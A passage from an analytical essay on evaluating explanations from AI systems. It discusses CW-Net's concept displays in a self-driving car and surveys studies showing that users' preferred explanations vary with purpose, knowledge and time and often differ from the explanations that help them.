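2. CW-Net, which sits in the middle of the planner, translates this summary into concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle".
3. The last part of the planner has to use these concepts when it decides what the car should do next.
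4. The car outputs the concepts as an explanation together with the path, in real time.

The researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes labelled with concepts. They designed it to imitate the original planner's decisions so that adding explanations would not change how the car drives. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that CW-Net's driving ability was within 1% of that of leading algorithms.

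CW-Net's explanation is part of the computation that turns sensor data into the car's path. If the planner slows down because the concept "close to cyclist" is active, the display shows the driver that concept. In the driving model that Cercola and colleagues tested, the explanations were much less closely connected to the car's planned path. Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" and contrasts them with sentences that are easy to understand but may be inaccurate.

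In one road test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety operator in the driver's seat assumed that the cone was the reason. The researchers removed the cone, but the car still stopped. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. This explanation was useful because it accurately described what the planner was responding to, even though it was wrong about the road. A benchmark that compared the explanation with the objects in the scene would have scored it as incorrect.

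In the other case, the car stopped reliably for a cyclist, and the safety driver concluded that the planner had recognised the danger. The display indicated that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. MIT News adds that the planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that the car stopped only because a separate emergency braking system activated when the car got too close. The driver became more careful around the cyclist after seeing the display.

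In the cyclist case, the emergency system caused the braking, and CW-Net explains only the planner. The case therefore contradicts Tomov's further claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking, when that claim is applied to the whole car. The display helped only because the driver knew enough to be suspicious when the expected concept was missing. A passenger who saw the car stop for the cyclist, but saw no cyclist mentioned on the display, might have thought the display was broken.

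### Whether drivers could predict the car

Kenny and colleagues judged the explanations by whether people could predict what the car would do, a measure close to simulatability. MIT News reports that in the tests on a private track, CW-Net helped the safety driver predict the car better in surprising situations. The explanations also significantly improved predictions in larger online studies, which used driving situations recorded in Las Vegas and participants without special expertise.

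This is better evidence of usefulness than ratings, particularly because it includes a real car, but some features of the tests probably favoured the explanations. Motional's team used an earlier, experimental planner that Tomov describes as having notable gaps, so there was plenty of strange behaviour to explain. The safety driver was experienced and was there to watch the car, whereas an ordinary owner might be tired or distracted. The online participants had to predict the car's next move but did not have to brake in response.

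A driver needs to predict what the car will do and to be warned in time to act. According to The Rundown AI's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* (2026), an important next step is to show that the insight arrives early enough for reliable intervention. In the cyclist case, the main benefit came afterwards. Once the driver knew about the weakness, they could slow down or switch to manual control sooner at the next cyclist, without having to interpret a display in the last second before a collision.

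### What an engineer needs

The cone and the cyclist also show how engineers use explanations. An engineer who investigates an unexpected stop has to find which part of the system caused it, because the repair depends on the part. If the planner detects vehicles that aren't there, the engineer may have to change its training data. If the planner doesn't respond to cyclists and the emergency brake keeps stopping the car in time, the engineer has to fix the planner before the brake acts too late. In the second case, "The car stopped because a cyclist was ahead" would sound plausible but hide the planner's fault.

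Engineers therefore need explanations to be faithful more than reassuring, and they need faithful explanations for every component that can move the car. They also need records. Kenny told MIT News that an engineer could use the data from the display to improve the system, and Omeiza and colleagues suggest a similar use for their logs.

It is less obvious that engineers need *sophisticated* explanations, as they do in Yang and colleagues' example. A phrase of about three words exposed the problem at the cone. It showed the researchers where to look, but they still had to find out why the planner inferred a vehicle that wasn't there. Tomov traces the error to the planner's past training data, which no phrase on a dashboard could have established. Confirming that the backup system had stopped the car for the cyclist also took follow-up analyses. An engineer may start from the same short message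 as the driver and then need much more detail to complete the repair.

These are a developer's accounts of its own product, and neither Tomov nor MIT News reports how many faults engineers found with and without CW-Net. Molaei and colleagues add that today's widely used explanation tools, such as Google's What-If Tool, were made for engineers who debug and monitor models, but this is not evidence that engineers find more faults with them.

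### Taste, time or a different question

Tomov begins with a driver, a robotaxi passenger and a test engineer who each experience the same unexpected stop. All of them wonder why the car stopped, whether it detected a hazard they cannot see, and whether it malfunctioned. If they all have the same questions, the engineer and the driver are a much weaker example of users who want different things, because one true answer could serve everybody.

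A driver, an engineer and a passenger may all ask why the car stopped, but for different reasons. The driver has to decide whether to take over, so she needs to know whether the car stopped for a real hazard or for no reason. The engineer wants to know which of several components stopped it. The passenger can't take over or debug the car, and may mainly want to know whether the rest of the ride will be safe. In van Fraassen's terms, the topic is the same but the contrast class, the set of alternatives the answer must rule out, changes. "The planner detected a stopped vehicle that isn't there" answers all three. "The emergency system braked, not the planner" fully answers the engineer, but the driver also needs to hear that the planner may miss the next cyclist.

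Available time explains much of the remaining difference in what people need from an explanation. A safety driver at 50 km/h has a second or two to read the display, but can spend an afternoon with the log once the car is parked, with the same tastes and knowledge. Molaei and colleagues' participants were ordinary drivers who had a keyboard and no traffic to watch, and they asked how autonomous cars work. So the relevant user group is often "people supervising a moving car" or "people investigating a stop", and one person can belong to both in a single day.

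The idea that drivers and engineers differ in taste has the least support. The students in Koo and colleagues' study liked the why message best, but they differed from one another only in which message they heard, and no engineers took part. To test this idea, a study would have to give engineers and drivers the same explanations, the same question and the same time to read, and none of the experiments described here did. CW-Net's display comes closest, since safety drivers and developers both used it, but nobody compared how well it served each group. It did serve both, which suggests that their needs overlap more than Yang and colleagues' example implies.

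### When the car errs, or nobody can take over

The argument that drivers have no time for detail is most convincing when the driver shares control with a car that works properly, as Koo and colleagues' students did. "Obstacle ahead" is a good message if there is an obstacle. But if the road looks empty, the driver needs to know whether the car has detected something hidden or made a mistake, because braking is right in the first case and may cause a rear-end collision in the second. That detail is worth an extra second if the driver has time for it.

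Drivers and passengers also differ in whether they can use an explanation that reveals an error. A false report of a stopped vehicle warns a supervising driver to watch the car more closely. A passenger who cannot intervene has no use for this information, and passengers in Omeiza and colleagues' study grew anxious over mistakes that didn't affect the driving. In this respect, the supervising driver's needs are closer to the engineer's than to the passenger's.

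A driver can also learn about a car's weaknesses before setting off. AAA Foundation's *The Impact of Drivers' Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* compared drivers who had a good understanding of adaptive cruise control with drivers who had a poor one. The system keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, but it does not react in every situation. When it failed to respond, the drivers who understood it well generally switched it off sooner and kept safer gaps, although both groups switched it off equally quickly in one test event. The study concerns what drivers knew, not explanations the car gave on the road, but it suggests that a driver could benefit from a fairly long global explanation at home and need only a brief reminder in traffic.

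When a car drives itself without supervision, the passenger has time to listen to a long explanation or ask for one, and Molaei and colleagues' participants had many questions. But some of Omeiza and colleagues' passengers found detailed explanations wordy and repetitive even on a four-minute drive. A car could therefore keep its unprompted remarks short and answer further questions on request. This is close to the combination of text and answers that worked well in Molaei and colleagues' second study.

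## How preferences vary with knowledge, purpose and time

The premise that which explanations are good depends on the user and the situation has to hold beyond cars, because people also receive explanations of loan decisions, diagnoses and recommendations. If the differences depend on a few things that a designer can know in advance, such as what the user is trying to do, a benchmark could have a separate answer key for each kind of user. Separate keys would help much less if the differences vary from person to person.

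### What the explanation is for

Liao and colleagues asked people to rate what matters in an explanation for different purposes. From earlier literature they drew up twelve criteria:

- *faithfulness* to how the model reaches its output
- *completeness*, covering everything the model uses
- *stability*, staying the same for similar cases
- *compactness*, giving only necessary information
- *comprehensibility*, being easy to understand
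- *uncertainty communication*, showing how confident the model is
- *translucence*, being open about the explanation's own limits
- *interactivity*, answering follow-up questions
- *personalization*, fitting the person's needs and preferences
- *actionability*, helping the person decide what to do next
- *coherence* with what the person already knows
- *novelty*, containing something the person did not know

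They also described six purposes: improving a model, judging what a system can do, making a decision with its help, adjusting how it works with one's data, learning about its subject, and auditing it.

The first survey went to 35 experts on explainability, nearly all researchers. Each expert considered one of five applications (personal investment, lending, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending) and rated the importance of every criterion for every purpose from 1 to 5. The second survey went to 32 crowd workers with experience of investing. They considered only the investment application and did not rate criteria for improving a model, which most of them had never tried to do.

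Both groups put faithfulness first overall, and openness about uncertainty and limits stayed near the top for nearly every purpose. Other criteria moved a long way. These are the mean ratings from both groups together:

| | Judging what a system can do | Making a decision | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
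| Compactness | 3.58 | 3.09 | 2.84 |

The surveyed experts' priorities varied significantly with the purpose of an explanation but not with the application. Comprehensibility tied for first place for judging a system but ranked seventh for auditing one, while completeness rose from eleventh to third. The purpose may therefore matter more than whether the system handles loans or diagnoses. But only about seven experts considered each application, so the survey could easily have missed a difference between applications.

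Compactness came near the bottom for most purposes, though it is close to what Yang and colleagues' driver is supposed to want. None of the purposes involved driving. The same people valued comprehensibility, so they may mind the effort of understanding an explanation more than its length.

Liao and colleagues suggest turning the ratings into weights and scoring an explanation method separately for each purpose. Trying this shows how much the purposes really differ. Suppose explanation A is easier to understand than explanation B by $a$ points, B is more complete by $b$ points, and they are otherwise equal. With the mean ratings as weights, A wins if

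$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{w_{\text{completeness}}}{w_{\text{comprehensibility}}}$$

The right-hand side is 3.45/4.24, or 0.81, for judging a system and 4.28/3.60, or 1.19, for auditing. A and B rank in opposite orders for the two purposes only if $a/b$ lies between 0.81 and 1.19. If A is much easier to understand and only slightly less complete, it ranks higher for both. So preferences can reverse, as the argument from differing users requires, but on these numbers only when the two explanations are fairly evenly matched.

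These numbers may understate the difference, because importance ratings don't show which criteria a user would refuse to trade away. An auditor who needs to see every component, for example, will not accept a gap in exchange for clearer prose. Participants also rated the criteria in the abstract, without using an explanation to audit a system or invest money. Liao and colleagues warn that the effects may be larger or smaller in actual behaviour.

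The experts and the crowd workers disagreed about personalization and, for some purposes, about interactivity. For adjusting a system, experts rated interactivity 4.31 and personalization 2.94, whereas crowd workers rated them 3.97 and 4.09. Liao and colleagues suggest that end users would rather have the system offer a suitable explanation than have to ask for one. They found no significant difference in how the two groups' priorities changed with purpose, though the samples were small.

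### Wanting to change something, and being in a hurry

People's reactions to actual explanations also depend on the purpose. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, studied automated homes and offices, where written rules control devices such as lamps, blinds and speakers. They showed 17 people six scenes in which the automation did something confusing. After each scene, participants ranked a causal explanation, a counterfactual explanation and no explanation. In one scene, a speaker was playing. The causal explanation was that there was no meeting and the social room was occupied. The counterfactual explanation was that the speaker would be off if there were a meeting.

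Participants had no overall preference between causal and counterfactual explanations. They tended to prefer the causal explanation under time pressure and the counterfactual when they wanted to change the situation, especially if it included something they could do. The same people ranked both kinds in every scene, so differences between people cannot account for the changes from scene to scene. Personal style still affected their choices. People who had said at the start that they liked short explanations and solutions chose counterfactuals more often, while those who liked longer explanations and reasons chose causal ones more often.

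Some of the preference was about wording. Participants rated the language of the causal explanations 4.24 out of 5 and that of the counterfactuals 2.94, but they rated the content almost equally, 3.53 against 3.65. A better-written counterfactual might therefore have done well even under time pressure. Participants also favoured causal explanations most in the initial scenes, so they may have needed time to get used to the counterfactual form. Trapp and colleagues recruited all 17 participants through personal contacts.

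The study is small but useful because the correctness of the explanations was not in dispute. The rules are written down, both explanations follow from them, and the researchers told participants that every explanation was correct. People still preferred different explanations in different situations, so their preferences did not reflect disagreement about how the system worked.

Time had a similar effect in Liao and colleagues' surveys. Comprehensibility mattered less for adjusting a system than for most other purposes, and one expert explained that someone adjusting a system "has time to stop and think for a while". This fits the contrast between a safety driver in traffic and the same driver after parking.

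### What the reader already knows

Differences in knowledge are the most obvious reason to write different explanations for different people. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 13,392 questions, such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?", that a language model has to answer for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. The answers explain the world, not a model's output, so the benchmark can test how well explanations fit a reader's knowledge but not whether they are faithful to a model.

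In the first experiment, people played the role of an educator. They read an explanation without knowing its intended level and chose the level it suited. Three people judged each explanation, and the majority choice counted. For 400 questions answered by GPT-4, the chosen level matched the intended one about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three levels. People judged most of these explanations suitable for high school. For 40 questions, Joshi and colleagues also collected explanations from the web, using sources that ranged from a forum for simple answers to research papers, and these matched 79% of the time. The researchers count themselves as lay people because they were not experts in the subjects, but they knew what the experiment would measure.

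The second experiment asked learners instead of educators, and its design is the most valuable part of the work:

1. A participant reads a question and an explanation from a randomly chosen level.
2. If the explanation contains no concept that is new to the participant, the next one comes from a higher level.
3. If it contains a new concept that the participant cannot connect to anything familiar, the next one comes from a lower level.
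4. The explanation counts as informative if it contains something new that the participant can connect to what they know.

This procedure finds the right level for a person without assuming that education determines it. On average, GPT-4's explanations were about 20% less informative, in relative terms, than those from the web. For participants with graduate degrees in physics, only 19% of the questions had an explanation that was both informative and written for graduates, even though the experiment used only explanations that people in the first experiment had assigned to the intended level. An explanation can therefore look right for graduates while a particular graduate learns nothing from it or can't follow it. For example, a physicist may know a lot about why the sky is blue but no more than anyone else about why countries have flags.

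Both experiments used GPT-4-0613, a version from 2023, so the 50% result is weak evidence of what current models can do. A newer approach steers a model towards a particular audience by changing its internal activations instead of only its instructions. *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (2026) tested this with three biologists, three game developers and three philosophers, and reported a trade-off between how specific explanations were to a group and how factual they were. A benchmark that rewarded only the fit to an audience could therefore encourage false explanations. The experts saw only explanations written for their own group, so the test could not show whether a philosopher would have preferred the biologists' version.

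Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, come closer to explaining an AI system. Their software plans tasks for teams of robots and people on a building site or a farm, and a language model explains the plan to AI experts, to domain experts in finance or administration, or to non-experts. Five computer scientists read 72 such explanations and guessed the intended reader:

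| Correct guesses | Building site | Farm |
|---|---|---|
| Written for AI experts | 44.0% | 90% |
| Written for domain experts | 55.0% | 56.7% |
| Written for non-experts | 36.7% | 23.3% |
| Overall, as reported | 49.8% | 62.4% |

Random guessing among the three profiles would be right 33.3% of the time, so the explanations carried some signs of their intended reader. Vázquez and colleagues write that explanations for AI experts were the easiest to recognise in both settings, but their own figures support this only for the farm. The rates by profile also average about 45% and 57%, somewhat below the overall figures. Because there were only five raters and they differed widely, the exact percentages deserve little weight.

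The study's design probably explains much of the low rate for non-experts. The 72 explanations covered every combination of reader, detail, tone and format, so half of those for non-experts had a formal, technical tone. Many also kept terms from the planning software, such as "Pareto optimality". Raters could hardly recognise these explanations as meant for lay readers, who would have found them almost impossible to use.

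### Objective within a group

If preferences depend on purpose, knowledge and time, a benchmark might still be objective for people who share all three. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) defends this position. It argues that explanation quality is *intersubjective*, meaning that each person uses an explanation slightly differently, but similar people will respond to it similarly. Native Spanish speakers who read an explanation in Spanish are one such group. Explanation quality therefore has no universal definition, but researchers can assess it objectively within a suitable group.

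The claim covers only what a reader can judge without access to the model. Schuff and colleagues assume the explanation is faithful and ask how good it is for its reader. They consider the common division into developers, domain experts and lay users a useful start, but recommend finer groups that also reflect people's social and cognitive characteristics.

Their position falls between the weak and the strong conclusion of the argument from differing users. They hold that no single answer key can serve everybody, but also that an explanation isn't good just because its recipient accepts it. Their claim depends on how "suitable" is defined. If a group is suitable whenever its members agree, the claim is true by definition, and a benchmark designer learns nothing from it. To test the claim, one has to define the group by something other than its ratings, such as language, training or purpose,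 and then see whether its members agree. Language passes this test easily, because an explanation in Spanish is useless to anyone who reads only English.

### How much members of a group disagree

Groups defined by occupation or background are much less useful for predicting which explanations people prefer. *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews* (Obaidi, Droste and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that asked 14 people to choose between two explanations of the Spotify app in each of 58 cases, one from ChatGPT 3.5 and one from engineers. The participants were aged 22 to 39, most worked or studied at a university, and 12 used a music app at least several times a week. Although the group was fairly uniform, its members were unanimous in only 3 cases, and in 31 cases neither explanation had a clear majority.

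Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.16, meaning that two participants picked at random would choose the same explanation about 58% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The people who marked evidence in ERASER's text datasets agreed far more, at 0.62 to 0.85. People apparently find it much easier to agree on which words support an answer than on which explanation is better.

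Obaidi and colleagues also asked eight engineers to choose between descriptions of what the app should explain. The engineers' agreement was 0.49, which means that two engineers picked at random made the same choice about 76% of the time. Professional training may have given them a shared standard. But they were judging requirements rather than explanations, and the two versions may have differed more clearly in quality, so the comparison does not show that experts agree more about explanations.

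Low agreement may have causes other than different needs. The participants had to choose one of the two explanations every time, so their choices would have been close to random when both were about equally good. They also often gave correctness as their reason, although ordinary users cannot check how Spotify works internally. Some of their disagreement was therefore about facts, and telling them which explanation was true might have settled it. Asking the same people again a month later could separate stable preferences from guesses.

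In a separate study with 32 people, Vázquez and colleagues found that people with the same profile also disagreed. They showed 15 AI experts a plan for the building site, explained in a detailed, formal paragraph. Eight rated the format 4 or 5 out of 5, and six rated it 1 or 2. For the farm, eleven rated the format 2, and four rated it 4 or 5. Knowing only that someone is an AI expert is therefore not enough to tell whether they want a paragraph.

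Replacing human raters with language models would make this disagreement look smaller than it is. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that people's ratings of recommendation explanations differed from one another substantially more than language models' ratings did. The models' ratings also favored a different kind of explanation from the one people rated highest. Agreement among models may therefore reflect a preference that no group of users shares.

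### How finely to divide users

A group can disagree a great deal and still have a reliable average. If $r$ is the correlation between two individual raters, the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing gives the expected correlation between the averages of two panels of $n$ raters each:

$$r_n = \frac{n\,r}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

For a choice between two options, kappa is approximately this $r$. With $r = 0.16$, a panel of 14 reaches about 0.73 and a panel of 50 about 0.90. So two panels of 50 people similar to Obaidi and colleagues' participants would largely agree on which explanations were more popular, even though one could barely predict any single member's choice.

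A benchmark can be objective within a group in the sense that it establishes what the group prefers on average, if it asks enough people. But the group's favourite explanation may not suit every member, and with agreement as low as a kappa of 0.16, it often will not. A single score per group would hide this disagreement, so the benchmark should at least report how many members preferred the other explanation.

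Smaller groups might agree better, but a benchmark would need many more raters. Six purposes, three levels of education and two amounts of time make 36 groups, which would require 1,800 people at 50 raters each. The evidence for dividing by purpose and time is the most encouraging, because the same people changed their preferences with the scene in the smart-home study, and both groups in Liao and colleagues' surveys shifted their priorities in similar ways. Education is a cruder guide because people with the same education can know different things, which is why Joshi and colleagues refused to combine their learners' answers by majority vote. A short test on the topic would probably measure knowledge better than a question about degrees.

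Tailoring explanations to individuals doesn't remove the uncertainty either. Vázquez and colleagues' 32 participants rated the first explanation, then chose the detail, tone and format they preferred, and the language model wrote a new version based on those choices. For the building site, six of the 13 non-experts rated the new level of detail higher than the old one, six rated it lower, and one gave the same rating. The model may not have followed their choices well, but the labels people give explanations are also unreliable. Of the 19 participants whose first explanation was meant to be detailed, 12 described it as a summary. Someone who asks for a "concise" or a "detailed" explanation may not mean what the designer means, and may not want it once they have read it.

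The people in each of these groups have similar preferences. A benchmark that scored what people do with an explanation might need fewer groups.

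## Whether the explanation people prefer is the one that helps them

Much of the evidence that users differ comes from asking them which explanation they prefer. An evaluation could rely on their answers if people always liked best the explanation that helped them most. To find out whether they do, an experiment has to keep apart at least four things it might measure. Take a driver who supervises the self-driving car and hears a short sentence each time it brakes:

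- *Liking*: she rates the sentence, or picks it over another one.
- *Felt understanding*: she says how well she understands why the car braked.
- *Simulatability*: she predicts what the car will do next.
- *Success at the real task*: she takes over when the car is about to make a mistake, and otherwise leaves it alone.

A driver could like a car's explanations because they are pleasant and clear, feel that she understands the car, and predict its behavior accurately most of the time, yet still miss the moments when she needs to intervene. Suppose the car handles 19 scenes out of 20 correctly. If she always expects it to behave correctly, she gets 95% of her predictions right, with or without an explanation, but misses every scene in which she needed to intervene.

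Yang and colleagues define persuasibility in a way that combines most of these measures. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes how understandable an explanation appears from its utility, or whether it helps people reach a goal such as a more accurate decision. Several experiments support this distinction.

### Rules about aliens

The warning that satisfaction cannot be the only standard rests on an experiment that Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) report in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They gave people sets of rules about what an alien likes to eat or which medicine it needs. The rules were presented as coming from a machine learning system, but the researchers wrote them by hand. They chose aliens because nobody has prior knowledge of them.

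Participants used the rules to predict the system's recommendation, to check a recommendation, or to say whether a change in one fact would alter the answer. Lage and colleagues varied the length of the rules, the number of intermediate concepts in them, and how often the same conditions came up. They also varied whether a concept had a name and a line of its own or appeared written out wherever the rules needed it. Of 900 recruits, 367 met the requirements, mainly by passing the practice questions. The table gives the estimated effects across the food and medicine versions:

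| Change to the rules | Response time | Rated difficulty (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more concept | +6 seconds | +0.18 to +0.25 | No significant effect |
| One more line | +1 second | +0.05 | No significant effect |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −8 to −13 seconds | −0.12 to −0.23 | No significant effect |
| Conditions repeated once more | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |

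(The effect of an extra line on time was statistically reliable in only one of the two versions, as was the effect of written-out concepts on difficulty.)

The table fits Yang and colleagues' claim that satisfaction follows response time rather than accuracy, but it is weaker support than it seems. "Satisfaction" in this study is a rating of how easy the explanation was to use, so slow explanations would be expected to score badly. Participants also earned more per hour if they finished quickly.

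Complicated rules slowed people down without making them less accurate because Lage and colleagues told them to put accuracy before speed. Accuracy did vary with the kind of question. In most of the six experiments, people gave significantly more wrong answers to questions about a changed fact than when predicting a recommendation, and they rated those questions harder. So ratings did track accuracy when accuracy varied. The study is better evidence that ratings track effort than that they are unrelated to accuracy.

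### Liking the explanation that hides the mistake

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found a sharper conflict between liking and success in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the time. Its explanation was either four photographs of plates it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Either kind could reveal a mistake. For example, one list named avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

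In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them were given the AI's recommendation and both kinds of explanation.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Predicted the AI correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred when making the decision | 37% | 63% |
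| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The four measures did not all favor the same explanation. People who made the decision liked the ingredient list better. They felt they understood the AI equally well with both explanations, and in the other experiment people predicted the AI equally well with both. But when the AI was wrong, people making the decision did significantly better with the photographs; when it was right, the difference was not significant. Explanations in general did help. People were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with a recommendation alone, and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation.

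People's preference also reversed between the experiments, so ratings collected in a simplified task may not show which explanation people prefer when they make decisions with the AI. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort is the reason. Predicting the AI's decision forces people to study the explanation, so they prefer the photographs, which are easier to understand. People who only want to make the right decision can trust the AI without studying the explanation, and a list of ingredients may impress them even if they don't check it.

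The experiments did not test this account directly, but a small follow-up fits it. Eleven people made the real decision while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention, and eight of them preferred the photographs. Buçinca and colleagues also repeated both main experiments and got the same main results. Ratings that people give in the abstract, as in Liao and colleagues' surveys, could differ even more from what they would like when using a system.

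### A clear model and an apartment with three bathrooms

If ratings mislead, simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output, looks like a good replacement, since a prediction is either right or wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model also use it better. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple formula. For some, the formula had two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and for others it had eight. Half of them could see how much each feature added to the price, and the other half saw a black box. For ordinary apartments, every version displayed the same prediction, so only the presentation of the model differed.

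For each apartment, participants went through three steps:

1. They guessed what the model would predict.
2. They saw the model's prediction.
3. They gave their own estimate of the selling price.

People who saw the clear model with two features did best at the first step. But in the third step, they stayed no closer to the model's prediction than people who saw the eight-feature black box did. Following the model more closely would have helped them on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the average participant.

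The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, needed or not, so its predictions were far too high. For the apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the model less than people with a black box did. Their price estimates were also worse for the other apartment, which had two bathrooms, but the reason is less clear because they did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction. A second experiment with prices closer to the American median gave much the same results.

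Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible formula gave people too much to look at. In the first two experiments, people did worst with a clear model that used eight features, and they predicted its output less accurately than a black box's. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those with a clear model then corrected its mistakes better than participants had in the first two. In the fourth, the researchers added a note that the last apartments were unusual, and the clear model's disadvantage essentially disappeared.

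So simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output, can improve while their performance at the task gets worse. This matters for Kenny and colleagues' tests of CW-Net, which scored people on predicting the car. But the apartment experiments suggest that the conflict depends on what else is displayed with the explanation. A warning such as "unusual scene" might let a driver benefit from details that would otherwise distract her.

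### The same sentences in a different order

A more recent experiment found no conflict between how well people felt they understood an explanation and how well they actually understood it. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) showed 122 people recommendations for a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each recommendation had a six-sentence explanation covering matters such as price, access and availability, and only the order of the sentences changed.

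To find an order for each person, the researchers had everyone write freely about four other offers, such as a phone plan and a cleaning service. Software estimated which kinds of information stood out in a person's texts and put the sentences containing them first. It then put side by side the two kinds that the person most often mentioned together. Every participant read one explanation in their own order, one in another participant's, one in an order based on the average of all the others, and one in an order that a language model chose based on the participant's profile. After each explanation disappeared, the participant said whether they would accept the recommendation and answered two multiple-choice questions about the explanation's content.

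| Order of the sentences | Correct answers | Agreed that they understood | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 86.5% | 63.1% | 39.3% |
| Another participant's | 66.0% | 32.8% | 41.0% |
| Average of the others | 63.9% | 34.4% | 45.9% |
| Language model's | 73.0% | 44.3% | 45.9% |

People felt they understood more and also scored higher on tests of understanding, but their acceptance of the recommendation did not differ significantly. An evaluation that measured only acceptance would have missed the improvement.

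The questions tested whether people had understood and remembered the text. Nobody had to predict what a recommender system would do or find a fault in one, so the result does not contradict the experiments with plates and apartments. Munduku and Negre did not test an order that participants had chosen themselves, so the study can't show whether people pick the order that suits them. A gain of 20 percentage points is remarkably large for rearranging six short sentences that people could read for as long as they liked, and somebody should repeat the experiment before designers rely on it. Munduku and Negre also cite Tintarev and Masthoff (2012), who found that personalised explanations could make people more satisfied but their decisions worse.

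### Herman's objection to approval as a target

User ratings may do more harm once researchers start to design explanations to score well on them. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes *descriptive* explanations, which are as faithful to the model as their form allows, from *persuasive* ones, which give up some faithfulness to suit the user. People tend to trust explanations that match their expectations, so if those expectations are wrong, explanations that agree with the mistake will at some point get higher ratings. Researchers publish and copy the methods that score well, so the bias can build up without anyone intending to deceive.

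In the CW-Net tests, for example, the explanation "stopping for the cyclist" would have matched the safety driver's mistaken belief about the planner, so it would probably have received a good rating.

Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani that supports the worry in Herman's paper, which contains no experiment of its own. Participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

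One of Herman's two remedies has two steps. A researcher first produces the most faithful explanation, for instance a decision tree 40 levels deep, and scores it without users. The researcher then cuts the tree to 10 levels so that people can read it, and can measure how much faithfulness is lost.

The other remedy is to write the user's expectations into the formula that the explanation method optimises. Herman proposes a penalty for disagreeing with the user, with a weight $C$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly the user trusts their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose the model gives a probability $f$ of braking for a cyclist, the user expects $u$, and the explanation states $e$. If one adds the penalty to the ordinary squared error against the model, the best value of $e$ follows:

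$$\min_e \;(e-f)^2 + C\,(e-u)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{f + C\,u}{1 + C}$$

With $f = 0.1$, $u = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, the explanation gives a value of about 0.37, so a planner that almost never brakes for cyclists appears to brake for them more than a third of the time. That is a bad explanation for a safety driver, but anyone can read $C$ off the formula and set it to zero. When researchers pick the explanations with the best ratings, a similar bias may distort the result, and nobody knows how strong it is.

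Herman's category of persuasion is rather broad, since it includes any simplification for the user's sake. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) accordingly summarises the dilemma as a trade-off between faithful explanations and easily understood ones. But leaving something out is different from bending an explanation towards what the user already believes. "Braking for a cyclist" omits nearly everything about the planner's computation, but it's still true if the cyclist was the reason. The same paper describes a consensus in the conceptual literature that good explanations overlap with human intuitions, a standard much closer to what Herman is worried about.

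### What preferences are still good for

Preferences still have some value. The alien experiment suggests that people notice how much time an explanation takes. Whether they like an explanation may also indicate whether they will read it. Suppose 30% of drivers read a detailed display and it helps 80% of them, while 90% listen to a short sentence and it helps 50% of them. The display then helps 24% of all drivers and the sentence helps 45%. But the display would do better in a laboratory task that makes people work through every explanation.

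However, people's preferences are imperfect evidence even of how much effort an explanation takes. The people who judged the plates preferred the list of ingredients, although participants in the prediction experiment had found it more demanding than the other explanation. Recording whether users read an explanation, where a designer can do so, is better than inferring it from ratings. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using ratings alongside measures of performance, not in place of them.

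Some explanations are meant to affect how the user feels. A passenger who cannot take control of the vehicle may want an explanation mainly to stay calm, and the obvious way to measure that is to ask how anxious they feel. Herman's objection is strongest here, because a false reassurance could score as well as a true one. The evaluation would need to check separately whether the explanation is true.

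### Relative to a user, but not a matter of opinion

Glasses that let one person read the bottom line of an eye chart may leave another unable to read the top one. How well the glasses work depends on the wearer, but it isn't a matter of opinion, because the letters are fixed and the wearer either can or can't read them.

Outcome measures for explanations work in the same way. A driver predicted the manoeuvre or she did not, whatever she thought of the explanation. For a group $g$ of $n$ people and a task $t$, the score of an explanation $e$ could be the share who succeed:

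$$S(e \mid g, t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in g} s_i(e, t)$$

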